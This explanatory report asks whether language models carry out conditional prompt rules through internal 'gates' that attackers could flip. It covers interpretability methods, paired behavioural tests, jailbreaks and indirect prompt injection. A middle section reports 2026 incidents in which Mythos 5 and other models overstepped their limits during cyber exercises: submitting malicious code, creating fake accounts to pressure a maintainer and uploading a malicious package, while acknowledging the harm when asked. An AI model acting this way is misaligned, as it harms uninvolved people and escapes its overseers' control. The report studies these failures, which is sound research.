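# Are conditional instructions implemented as gates that adversaries can flip?

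## What a conditional instruction is and what would make it a gate

A conditional instruction tells a language model what to do depending on whether a condition holds. Companies that build products on language models put many of these instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. A shop's support assistant might be told to "issue a refund only if the order is under 30 days old", and an assistant with access to customer files might be told "do not disclose the record unless the user is the account holder". *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) describes the prompts of working products as dense with conditionals, from guardrails to rules about which software tool to call.

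Both example rules have a condition and an action. The conditions, which can be true or false, are "the order is under 30 days old" and "the user is the account holder". The action is what the model should do after judging the condition, which is to refund or decline under the first rule and to disclose or withhold under the second. The model can calculate an order's age from its date, which the shop's software can supply. But nothing a user types can establish that they are the account holder, so unless a login system passes its result to the model, the model has only the user's claim to rely on.

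A model might carry out the refund rule using a gate, which in this report means a localized internal component or signal whose state determines whether a later behaviour occurs. Engineers could monitor or protect a gate, and an adversary could try to flip it. If the model has no gate, attackers and defenders need other methods.

### What the rules forbid and what they leave open

The meaning of these rules depends heavily on small words. Each row of the table is one way a case can turn out, and each of the last four columns shows whether that outcome obeys or breaks one version of the refund rule.

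| Order under 30 days old? | Refund issued? | Refund **if** under 30 days | Refund **only if** under 30 days | Refund **if and only if** under 30 days | No refund **unless** under 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| yes | no | breaks | obeys | breaks | obeys |
| no | yes | obeys | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| no | no | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys |

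*Chapter 7*, from a set of logic notes (Cohen, 2004), gives the textbook account behind the columns. "If" introduces a sufficient condition, "only if" a necessary one, and "unless" means "if not", which is why the "only if" and "unless" columns match.

The shop's actual rule uses "only if", so only a refund on an order that is 30 days old or more breaks it. The rule permits refunds on newer orders but doesn't require them, so an assistant that refused every refund would never break it. The record rule works the same way, since its wording alone doesn't entitle the account holder to the record. LibreTexts' *The Logic of Only, Only-If, and Unless* gives the example of a student who will not get an A unless registered, although registering does not earn the student an A.

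Most people read more than that into a conditional. In Cohen's example, Betty announces that if it rains the picnic will not be held, and her listener concludes that without rain it will be. But Betty could add, without contradicting herself, that the picnic might be cancelled even if it stays dry. The shop could likewise write "only if the order is under 30 days old, and even then not for opened software". So readers infer the promise of a refund on new orders, usually correctly, and anyone who tests the assistant has to decide whether to hold it to that promise.

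The choice matters because models can learn shortcuts. In *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn of a shortcut like "if you see a password, refuse". A model that learns it scores very well on tests of secrecy, so they added tasks where the password is not confidential and refusing counts as failure. For a safety rule, the worse error is usually a false permit, in which the model takes the restricted action even though the condition for it is not met. But if only false permits are counted, an assistant that does nothing gets a perfect score.

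Laboratory rules tend to specify what to do both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. Thavarasa and Sukumar's standard rule is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", so its "if" behaves like "if and only if". Results about such rules may not carry over directly to one-sided prohibitions.

The table also doesn't show which part of a conditional depends on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) discusses the sentence "If you touch me, I'll scream". Textbook logic treats it as equivalent to "you touch me only if I scream", which reverses the dependence. Someone who writes a refund rule intends the order's age to determine the refund. An assistant that refused a refund on an old order because the customer was rude would match a permitted row of the table without using the condition. Correct answers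 therefore reveal little about mechanism. As Thavarasa and Sukumar point out, a correct completion is consistent both with a model that has separate parts for testing the condition and choosing the answer, and with a model that mixes the two.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

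The layers do not replace the vector; they add to it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens it to addressable memory, in which components store results for later components to pick up. Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others, in proportion to learned weights. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. Following the account in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), and leaving out some normalization, one layer changes the vector h at a position in two steps:

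h′ = h + (outputs of the attention heads, which draw on this position and all earlier ones)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. This late stage, where the model's state becomes output words, is called the readout.

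A prompt might contain the refund rule, an order 45 days old and a request for money back. The order's age enters the computation at its own position. Somewhere in its layers the model has to compare 45 with 30, and the result has to reach the last position, where the model computes its next word. Within a single pass, only attention heads can move information between positions. Models that write out their reasoning first can also write down the verdict and read it back. In interpretability research, a circuit is the path through heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains.

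One standard way to find out what such a path carries is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations, the numbers inside a running model. For example, one could train a probe on hundreds of orders and test whether it can tell old from new at layer 15. If it can, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Gaperon's developers planted a trigger during training, three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues found that probes for French detected almost nothing through most of the middle and late layers, even though disrupting the signal in those layers stopped the switch.

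Activation patching is the causal test. An experimenter copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component matters to the answer. For the refund rule, the base prompt might describe a 12-day-old order and the donor prompt, whose activations the experimenter copies, a 45-day-old one. With D standing for the score of "refund" minus the score of "decline", a common measure of the effect is

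recovery = (D after patching − D of the base) / (D of the donor − D of the base)

Zero means that the patch did nothing, and one that it moved the model all the way to the donor's answer.

A weakness of the method is that the apparent location of a decision can depend partly on how the experimenter makes the contrasting prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the prompt's key words with swapping them for similar words. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, an older model, adding noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommend swapping, which keeps the input ordinary.

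In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Unlike patching, this needs no donor prompt at that moment.

### Written rules, trained policies and the order of authority

The refund rule exists only in the prompt. Someone could change its threshold, condition and actions without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that a model has to assemble, as it runs, whatever mechanism executes such a rule.

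Other conditions are trained into the weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave, which includes a hard boundary against helping someone make a bomb and extra safeguards for users under 18. Both are conditional, and both should hold even when no developer has put them in a prompt. OpenAI presents the document as a target and acknowledges that its production models do not fully meet it, partly because no training process covers every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which organizes the guidance around five values and puts more weight on judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Gaperon's Latin trigger is also a trained condition, but a much cruder one, because it depends on a fixed string of words, while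 a safety policy would need to assess harm or age.

The instruction hierarchy is the intended order of authority in which system instructions outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs such as search results. It combines the two kinds of rule, because developers train this order into models so that the models keep following rules written in prompts. Guo and colleagues add a rank for application developers between system and user. Their definition starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranks from the top. At each rank, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it skips that rank.

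The definition gives sensible results in the shop example. If the order is 45 days old, the system rule excludes every response that issues a refund. Adding the customer's demand for a refund would leave no allowed responses, so the demand is dropped. If the order is 12 days old, the rule doesn't exclude refunds and the demand goes through. But in both cases the model has to get the order's age right before the hierarchy can help. This limit is clearer with the record rule. The hierarchy covers a stranger who tells the assistant to ignore its rules, because that is a low-ranking instruction. But if the stranger claims to be the account holder, there is no conflicting instruction to rank. The claim is about whether the rule's condition holds, and a model can rank every message correctly and still believe it.

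A model also cannot determine which messages have authority by sorting them once and for all into instructions and data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email fetched by a tool, whose text is plain information in one context but carries a directive to share confidential project details in another.

### Four tests for a gate

The gate metaphor is attractive and easy to apply to any internal signal that correlates with refusal. Four properties make it possible to test whether a signal is a gate.

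A gate is localized, meaning that an experimenter can trace it to a band of layers, a token position, a handful of heads or a direction in the residual stream. Localization is a matter of degree. The heads that detect Gaperon's trigger are spread over several layers, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, but all the information they gather passes through the last token position. Whether this mechanism counts as localized depends on which part of it one examines.

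A gate is also causal, so changing it changes the behaviour. For the refund rule, changing the gate should turn a refund into a refusal and a refusal into a refund. Patching or steering can establish this, but probe readings cannot.

A gate is separable if an experimenter can change it without disturbing the rest of the rule. If a patch makes the model treat a 12-day-old order as too old, the model should still connect "too old" with declining and write a coherent reply. Otherwise the patch may have swapped one answer word for another or broken something. The bottleneck in Gaperon is poorly separable, because corrupting the last position removes the trigger's effect but also damages the model's other abilities.

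A gate is also reusable, meaning that it works the same way for other rules. If a vector that reverses the refund decision encodes "condition not met" in general, it should also reverse the decision for the record rule, which has different wording and actions. This is the most demanding of the four tests and the easiest to leave out, because an experimenter can fit a vector to one rule, see it flip that rule every time, and never try it on another.

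An adversary who wants one refund needs only a causal handle, even a messy one, but an engineer who wants a single monitor for every rule in a system prompt needs all four properties.

### Three pictures of the mechanism

The simplest hypothesis is that a model has one reusable switch. The switch evaluates whatever condition the prompt contains and sets a common "permitted" or "forbidden" signal, which controls the action. This is plausible because researchers have found transformers using the same components for different tasks. The hypothesis predicts that a patch that reverses the refund rule will also reverse the record rule. One monitor would then cover both rules, but one attack would also work against both.

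Another possibility is that the model has a switch for the condition but none for the action. It would form a verdict such as "true" or "false" in an identifiable place, but the step from verdict to response would depend on the response's particular words. Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiments favour this picture for short artificial rules. If it holds more widely, an engineer could read off whether the model judged the order to be under 30 days old, but would find no general-purpose switch for making it decline.

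In the last picture, the rule, the customer's pleading, the order data and the habits acquired in training all push the output scores toward or away from a refund, and their combined effect decides whether it goes ahead. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses similar language when it describes models that internally overweight a user's request relative to the system instruction above it. On this view, an experimenter would find many small effects and no decisive one, and extra text could change the outcome by degrees. An adversary would have no gate to flip but could still add text that pushes the scores toward a refund.

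These pictures can each be right about a different stage of the computation. A model could assess an order's age in one compact place, and the result could then compete with the influence of a customer's insistence. The pictures could also be right about different rules, because a numerical threshold in the prompt has little in common with a refusal policy instilled through long training.

### What an adversary can touch

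Most adversaries can only send messages and read the replies. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can argue, lie about the date or pretend to be the manager. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) classes such messages as jailbreaks when they try to override the system's safety instructions.

Other adversaries can plant text where the model will later retrieve it, such as in a web page, an incoming email or the notes field of an order. This is called indirect prompt injection. These adversaries need not take part in the conversation, and the user may be their victim. Retrieved text ranks lowest in the order of authority, so it should have the least influence on the model. It can still do harm if the model follows it as an instruction, or if it gives false information about a fact the condition depends on.

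White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's internal activations or weights. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has it, but a customer typing into a shop's chat window does not. Patching and steering both require this access, which is why Thavarasa and Sukumar could test only open models and why they rate the risk of misuse from their method as limited. People who can slip material into a model's training data have less control over its weights, but it can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

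Reversing a condition by patching therefore does not show that a customer could reverse it by typing. An experimenter can write any numbers into the residual stream, whereas a customer can produce only the internal states that some text leads to. How much these two sets of states overlap is an empirical question. The shop can block access to its servers, but it cannot run a support assistant without letting customers type.

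## Measuring whether a model obeys a condition

A shop can learn a good deal about whether its assistant follows the refund rule by sending it requests and recording what it does, without looking inside the model. The most informative tests use pairs of requests that differ only in the fact that settles the condition. The tester keeps the system prompt, customer, product and complaint the same, but makes the order 12 days old in one version and 45 in the other. If the assistant refunds the newer order and declines the older one, the order's age almost certainly made the difference. The only other thing that varied was the randomness in how the model picks words, which repeated runs average out.

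Unpaired requests can contain accidental clues about whether the condition is met, such as an angrier tone in messages from customers with old orders. The tester also has to record what the assistant does. An assistant connected to payment software can write a refusal and still trigger the refund, so the payment log is better evidence than the reply.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 100 pairs, which makes 200 cases, and gets these results.

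| Invented results | Refund issued | Refund declined |
|---|---|---|
| Order under 30 days old (100 cases) | 90 | 10 |
| Order 30 days old or more (100 cases) | 6 | 94 |

The six refunds on old orders are false permits, so the false-permit rate is 6%. The ten declined requests on new orders are false refusals, in which the assistant withholds the action although the condition holds, and their rate is 10%. The tester can also calculate how far the condition moves the behaviour:

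difference in action rates = 90% − 6% = 84 percentage points

An assistant that refunded every new order and no old ones would score 100. An assistant that ignored order age would score about zero, whether it refunded everybody, nobody or a random half of customers. Since a false refusal doesn't break a rule worded with "only if", it makes sense to report the two error rates separately and let the shop decide how much each error matters.

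The pairs contain more information than the table shows. Suppose that in 85 pairs the assistant refunded the new order and declined the old one, in 5 it refunded both, in 9 it declined both, and in 1 it declined the new order and refunded the old one. The difference of 84 points is the 85 correct switches minus the 1 reversed one. The 5 pairs with two refunds are most worth reading closely, because something in those requests, perhaps a sad story or a claim to be a loyal customer, may have outweighed the date.

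A clean result from 100 cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an assistant's true false-permit rate were 3%, about one in twenty runs of 100 old orders would still contain no false permits, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases. Even then, the figure applies only to requests like the ones in the test. An assistant that easily tells apart orders of 12 and 45 days might do worse at 29 and 31 days, or when it has to work out the age from two dates in different formats. An adversary will look for whichever requests work, so an average over ordinary customers is a poor measure of the risk from a determined adversary.

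### How an unbalanced test hides the failure

Real requests rarely split evenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 950 of a shop's next 1,000 refund requests concern new orders. An assistant that refunds everything has an accuracy of 95%. The assistant in the table, with the same error rates as before, gets 855 of the new orders and 47 of the old ones right, for an accuracy of 90.2%. The assistant that ignores the rule therefore scores higher, even though it issues 50 improper refunds and the other issues only 3.

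If most of the requests in a test of the record rule came from strangers, an assistant that never discloses anything would instead score well. Averaging the percentage correct in each half of the test fixes this. The assistant in the table then scores 92%, and any assistant that always does the same thing scores 50%.

A published score for "instruction following" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test included cases where the condition was false, and whether acting in those cases counted as an error.

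### Conditions in the prompts of real agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the system prompts of 50 working agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industry. It combines these prompts with user queries to make 707 instructions, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. A constraint might concern a reply's format, its content or the use of a tool. Some constraints always apply, while others are conditional, such as a requirement to include a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. Conditions are a large part of what developers ask of agents. Qi and colleagues put conditional constraints at about 42.6% of "real-world applications", though it is unclear whether they counted constraints or whole applications.

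GPT-4o scored 87.0 on IFEval, an older benchmark of short artificial prompts, but satisfied only 58.5% of the constraints in AGENTIF. It satisfied 35.1% of conditional constraints, compared with 58.0% of constraints stated plainly. DeepSeek-V3 had the best result on conditional constraints, at 41.5%, and no model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations behind the ones companies now use, so the scores aren't an estimate of how often a current model breaks a condition.

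The error analysis remains more useful. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the condition and kept only the requirement. They attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition if the model then complied, and to difficulty carrying out the requirement if it still failed. More than 30% of the failures were of the first kind. The method is rough, because deleting the condition also makes the instruction shorter and more direct, which could help a model for other reasons. But it gives early evidence that models can fail at checking a condition separately from performing an action.

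AGENTIF's scoring leaves out every conditional constraint whose condition didn't hold. A model that included the keyword in every reply, long or short, would lose no points on that constraint. In the refund example, this would mean scoring only new orders and leaving out old ones. AGENTIF therefore can't measure false permits, which a developer needs to measure when writing safety rules against improper refunds or leaked records. Some tests of access control do include the omitted cases, and compare a rule in the prompt with a separate checker.

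### What happens as rules accumulate

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five newer models to write a short essay while obeying 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 960 essays, and a program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that obeyed all their rules.

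| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

No model produced a perfect essay at 120 or 160 rules. Longer lists give a model more chances to break a rule, and one broken rule spoils the essay, but a rough calculation shows that this explains only part of the drop. If Sonnet 5 obeyed each rule independently and as reliably in a long list as in a list of ten, its rate of perfect essays would be 0.938⁴, or about 77%, at 40 rules and 0.938⁸, or about 60%, at 80. The measured rates were 23.8% and zero. The extra rules were also the simpler word rules, which should have made the measured rates higher than the calculated ones. So the models seem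 to have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew, or the rules interfered with each other.

Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, the share of individual rules obeyed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. A placement that improves compliance in one model may therefore reduce it in another, so a developer who changes models should rerun the tests.

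Eliav's rules were unconditional, so all of them applied to every essay. A shop's prompt might contain 80 conditional rules, only three of which apply to a given message. That could make the task easier, because the model has only three rules to follow, or harder, because it has to work out which three. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. It does show that a model may follow a rule when tested on it alone but break it in a long prompt, so the paired cases should be run with the whole system prompt.

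### Negation and the meaning of "if"

To obey a condition, a model has to understand it. The Wason selection task, a classic psychological puzzle, tests that understanding by asking which of four cards must be turned over to check a rule. For the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", one side of each card might say whether blood was spilled, and the other whether the nurse wore gloves. If the visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", the right answer is to turn over "blood" and "no gloves", because only those cards could reveal a violation.

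*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on 160 such problems. Half the problems used deontic rules, which state what someone must or must not do, and half used arbitrary pairings of numbers and letters. Like people, every model did better on the deontic rules. Without examples in the prompt, scores on those rules ranged from 17.5% for the small Gemma 3 4B to 100% for gpt-oss-120b, a model that reasons before it answers.

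The mistakes fit what psychologists call matching bias, the tendency to choose cards that match the words of the rule and overlook any "not". When a rule required something, such as "must wear gloves", the violating card was the negative one, "no gloves", and Llama 3.3 70B picked that kind of card only 47.5% of the time. When a rule forbade something and the violating card named it, the model picked the card every time. A prohibition can therefore be easier to check than a requirement, because its wording already names what to look for. gpt-oss-120b and both Qwen 3 reasoning models showed no such bias on this measure, choosing the violating card in every deontic problem of either kind. So simple negation in a short rule is probably no longer a serious obstacle for models that reason before answering.

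It is less clear what models infer from "if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In a typical item, Mary promises that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. Her promise doesn't strictly settle this, but people answered "no" more than 88% of the time, so they took "if" to mean "if and only if".

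Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the textbook meaning of "if" and drew no conclusion about the money. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "if and only if", even in sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. People adjusted their reading to the sentence at least some of the time, whereas most of the models applied one reading throughout. A company's reputation was not much of a guide to how its models read "if", and Morosi and colleagues found no reliable difference between open and closed models, or between reasoning models and others.

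This split matters for the refund rule. Suppose a developer writes "if the order is under 30 days old, issue a refund" and means it to exclude older orders. A model that reads "if" as "if and only if" will interpret the rule that way, but a model that keeps to the textbook meaning will interpret it as not covering older orders, and may default to helping the customer. Adding "otherwise decline" removes the ambiguity. However, Morosi and colleagues tested what models conclude from somebody's words, not what models do when the words are their own instructions, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

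Models can also make errors when a prompt redefines a familiar term. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short logic problems, some of which redefined a familiar symbol, such as using AB to mean "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B". Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro answered 90% of the problems correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 80%, and some of the errors came from using the usual meaning. The sample is tiny, and only three problems separate Gemini from the other two. The results still suggest a check for any rule that defines its own terms. If a rule defines "new" as "under 30 days old", for example, the test should include an order that is new in the ordinary sense but not in the rule's.

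### The gap around "only if" and "unless"

The shop's rule uses "only if", and many safety policies use "unless", but none of these experiments measured how models handle either expression. Abe and colleagues used "if" throughout, as did Morosi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues sorted constraints by whether they had a condition, regardless of the word that introduced it.

The closest evidence comes from rules with two negations, which Abe and colleagues included in their tests. "No refund unless the order is under 30 days old" has this form, because it is logically the same as "if the order is not under 30 days old, do not issue a refund". When the two-negation rules were deontic, gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of their four reasoning models, selected each of the two correct cards 90% of the time. This suggests that the model can usually handle the logic, but the prompts stated the rules with "if"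 and "not". A model may be less reliable when it has to work out the meaning of "unless" itself.

The paired test can fill the gap with little work. A tester writes the refund rule four ways, with "if", "only if", "if and only if" and "unless", and runs the same 200 cases against each version. Differences in the false-permit rate would then come from the wording alone. The tester needs one more kind of case to separate "only if" from "if and only if". The prompt could add a rule against refunds on opened software, and a customer could ask to return some bought 12 days ago. The "only if" rule, read correctly, leaves the assistant free to decline. If the assistant reads "only if" as a promise of a refund on every new order, the two rules will conflict, and it may grant the refund.

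### When judging and acting come apart

The failures described so far probably came from misunderstanding the condition. Incidents from 2026 show that a strong model can also correctly say whether a condition is met when asked, yet act as if the opposite were true.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious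 code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm followed.

The condition was whether the target belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a paired test of how much this condition affected the model. They replayed the incident from just before the attack, with simulated tools and no internet connection. The model resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue the task in some replays and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise in others.

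After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. By the measure used in the refund example, the new facts had a large effect on the model's answers and about zero effect on its actions.

An explicit order worked much better than the facts did. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, which is far below 100% but too high for a rule that protects strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such an order in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might be more likely to follow it.

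Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. The size of the mismatch between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

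Anthropic had found a similar pattern in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four earlier incidents at the company. In one, the testers told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access when it did, and the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The researchers replayed that run from just before the model committed to the plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

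Two other variations did change the model's behavior. One was an unambiguous line saying that the server was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The other was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had come in between. This is a reason to test conditional rules on long tasks as well as single questions, because a model that follows a rule in its first reply may no longer follow it by the fourth.

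Anthropic's finding that a single line was decisive is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that 16 edits changed nothing. The scenarios differed, and Anthropic put its line right before the decision, while AISI put its edits in a summary followed by up to 50 more turns. The reminder's fading effect suggests that distance from the decision could explain the different results, but neither organization tested that directly.

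The two failures can also involve different conditions. In another incident from Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise included it and hardly checking whether the attack was allowed. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

### Why the behaviour does not reveal the mechanism

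Several mechanisms would produce the same record from Mythos 5. The model may have identified its target as real, but this did not affect its decision. It may not have judged whether the target was real until a researcher asked. It may have wrongly concluded during the task that the target was simulated, in which case a rule like "attack only simulated targets" was working properly on a false input. Or it may have detected the danger, but the plan already under way had a stronger influence on what it did. The replays allow one more explanation, because everything in them was simulated, and a model that detected this would have had grounds to discount statements to the contrary.

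Some of Anthropic's results fit the idea of a wrong verdict. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, when the model was deep in the task, its written reasoning clearly labelled about 1% of them that way. Its answers to follow-up questions were also an imperfect measure of its judgement, because it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinarily and 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

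In its first report on the July incident, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. Anthropic first attributed its own incidents to the model's sincere belief that the targets were simulated, but withdrew that explanation in September because it relied on the model's reports of its own beliefs.

Suppose a refund assistant is told to refund only orders that are at most 30 days old, but it refunds a 45-day-old order. Asked afterwards, it correctly replies that 45 is more than 30. This shows that it can make the comparison, but not whether it did so before paying or whether the result influenced the payment. To find out, an experimenter has to locate the result of the comparison inside the model, change it partway through the computation, and see whether the refund decision changes too.

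## Finding the condition and the action inside the model

In August 2026, Thavarasa and Sukumar published an experiment of this kind in *Test, then Route*, using a much simpler rule than a refund policy. Partway through the computation, they changed the model's internal representation of whether the condition was met, and the answer changed too nearly every time. They then looked for a similar switch for the action, but the only one they found was tied to the particular words of the answer.

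### The rule and the models

The standard rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt stated the rule, gave eight worked examples, such as the number 6 followed by "dog", and ended with a new number for the model to answer. Because each answer was a single token, the decision could be read from the scores of two words at one position. By contrast, a refund assistant's reply might begin with "Unfortunately", "Thanks" or the customer's name, so an experimenter would first have to decide which openings count as declining.

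Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. All three are small, with between 4 and 12 billion weights. They gave each model the same 250 items in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. Native speakers checked the translations of the rule and the examples, while the numerals and animal names stayed the same in every language. They also repeated the test for all 18 combinations of model and language with "fox" and "owl" in place of "dog" and "cat".

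The models answered between 92.6% and 100% of the items correctly. The analysis kept only items for which the model also answered every related prompt correctly. The results therefore describe how a model follows a rule when it succeeds, and don't explain failures such as an assistant issuing a refund on an old order.

### Four prompts that separate the verdict from the word

Patching with only two prompts can't show whether a layer represents the result of the condition or the final answer. Suppose the base prompt contains the number 7 and the donor prompt the number 2, and that copying the donor's activation at some layer changes the answer from "dog" to "cat". That layer might represent that the condition is false, which later layers turn into "cat", or it might already represent the word "cat" because earlier layers have applied the condition.

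Thavarasa and Sukumar told these apart by adding two prompts with the rule swapped, so that numbers greater than 5 lead to "cat" and the rest to "dog". Their four prompts cover every combination of the rule's mapping (which word goes with which truth value) and the condition's outcome. The last two columns of the table show the answer to expect after copying each prompt's activation into the base run.

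| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Its own answer | After the patch, if the layer carries the verdict | After the patch, if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | | |
| Changed outcome | dog, otherwise cat | 2 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Changed mapping | cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changed | cat, otherwise dog | 2 | false | dog | cat | dog |

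The changed-outcome prompt can't separate the two explanations, because both predict "cat". In the bottom two rows, patching in the donor's truth value should give a different answer from patching in its answer word. In the last row, both the base and the donor lead to "dog" when they run normally. If the layer carries the truth value, the patch puts "false" into a prompt whose rule pairs "false" with "cat". The model should then answer "cat", which it would not do if the patch only copied the word "dog".

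The same design would work for refunds. The swapped rule might be a recall policy under which the shop refunds only orders at least 30 days old, so a 45-day-old order leads to a refund. An experimenter could copy an activation from that prompt into an ordinary one with a 12-day-old order. If the model then declined the refund, the activation must have carried something about the order being old, since the answer to the prompt it came from was "refund".

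One layer at a time, the experimenters copied the donor's entire residual-stream vector at the last token position into the base run, patching both from true to false and from false to true. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes patches that restore a behaviour, which show that an activation is sufficient for it, from patches that break a behaviour, which show that an activation is necessary. When the two prompts call for opposite answers, a flip is evidence of both sufficiency and necessity, because it removes one answer and produces the other.

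### Measuring how far a patch moves the answer

One of the two measures was the recovery introduced earlier, R. Let LD, for logit difference, stand for the score of "dog" minus the score of "cat", and suppose it is +4 in the base run. This makes "dog" e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "cat". In the donor run LD is −4, so "cat" is 55 times as probable. After the patch, LD is −1.36. Then

R = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD donor − LD base) = (−1.36 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.67

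The patch moved the scores two-thirds of the way to the donor's. "Cat" is now about four times as probable as "dog", so the answer has changed, though "cat" has a smaller lead than in the donor run. With these symmetrical numbers, the answer changes once R passes 0.5.

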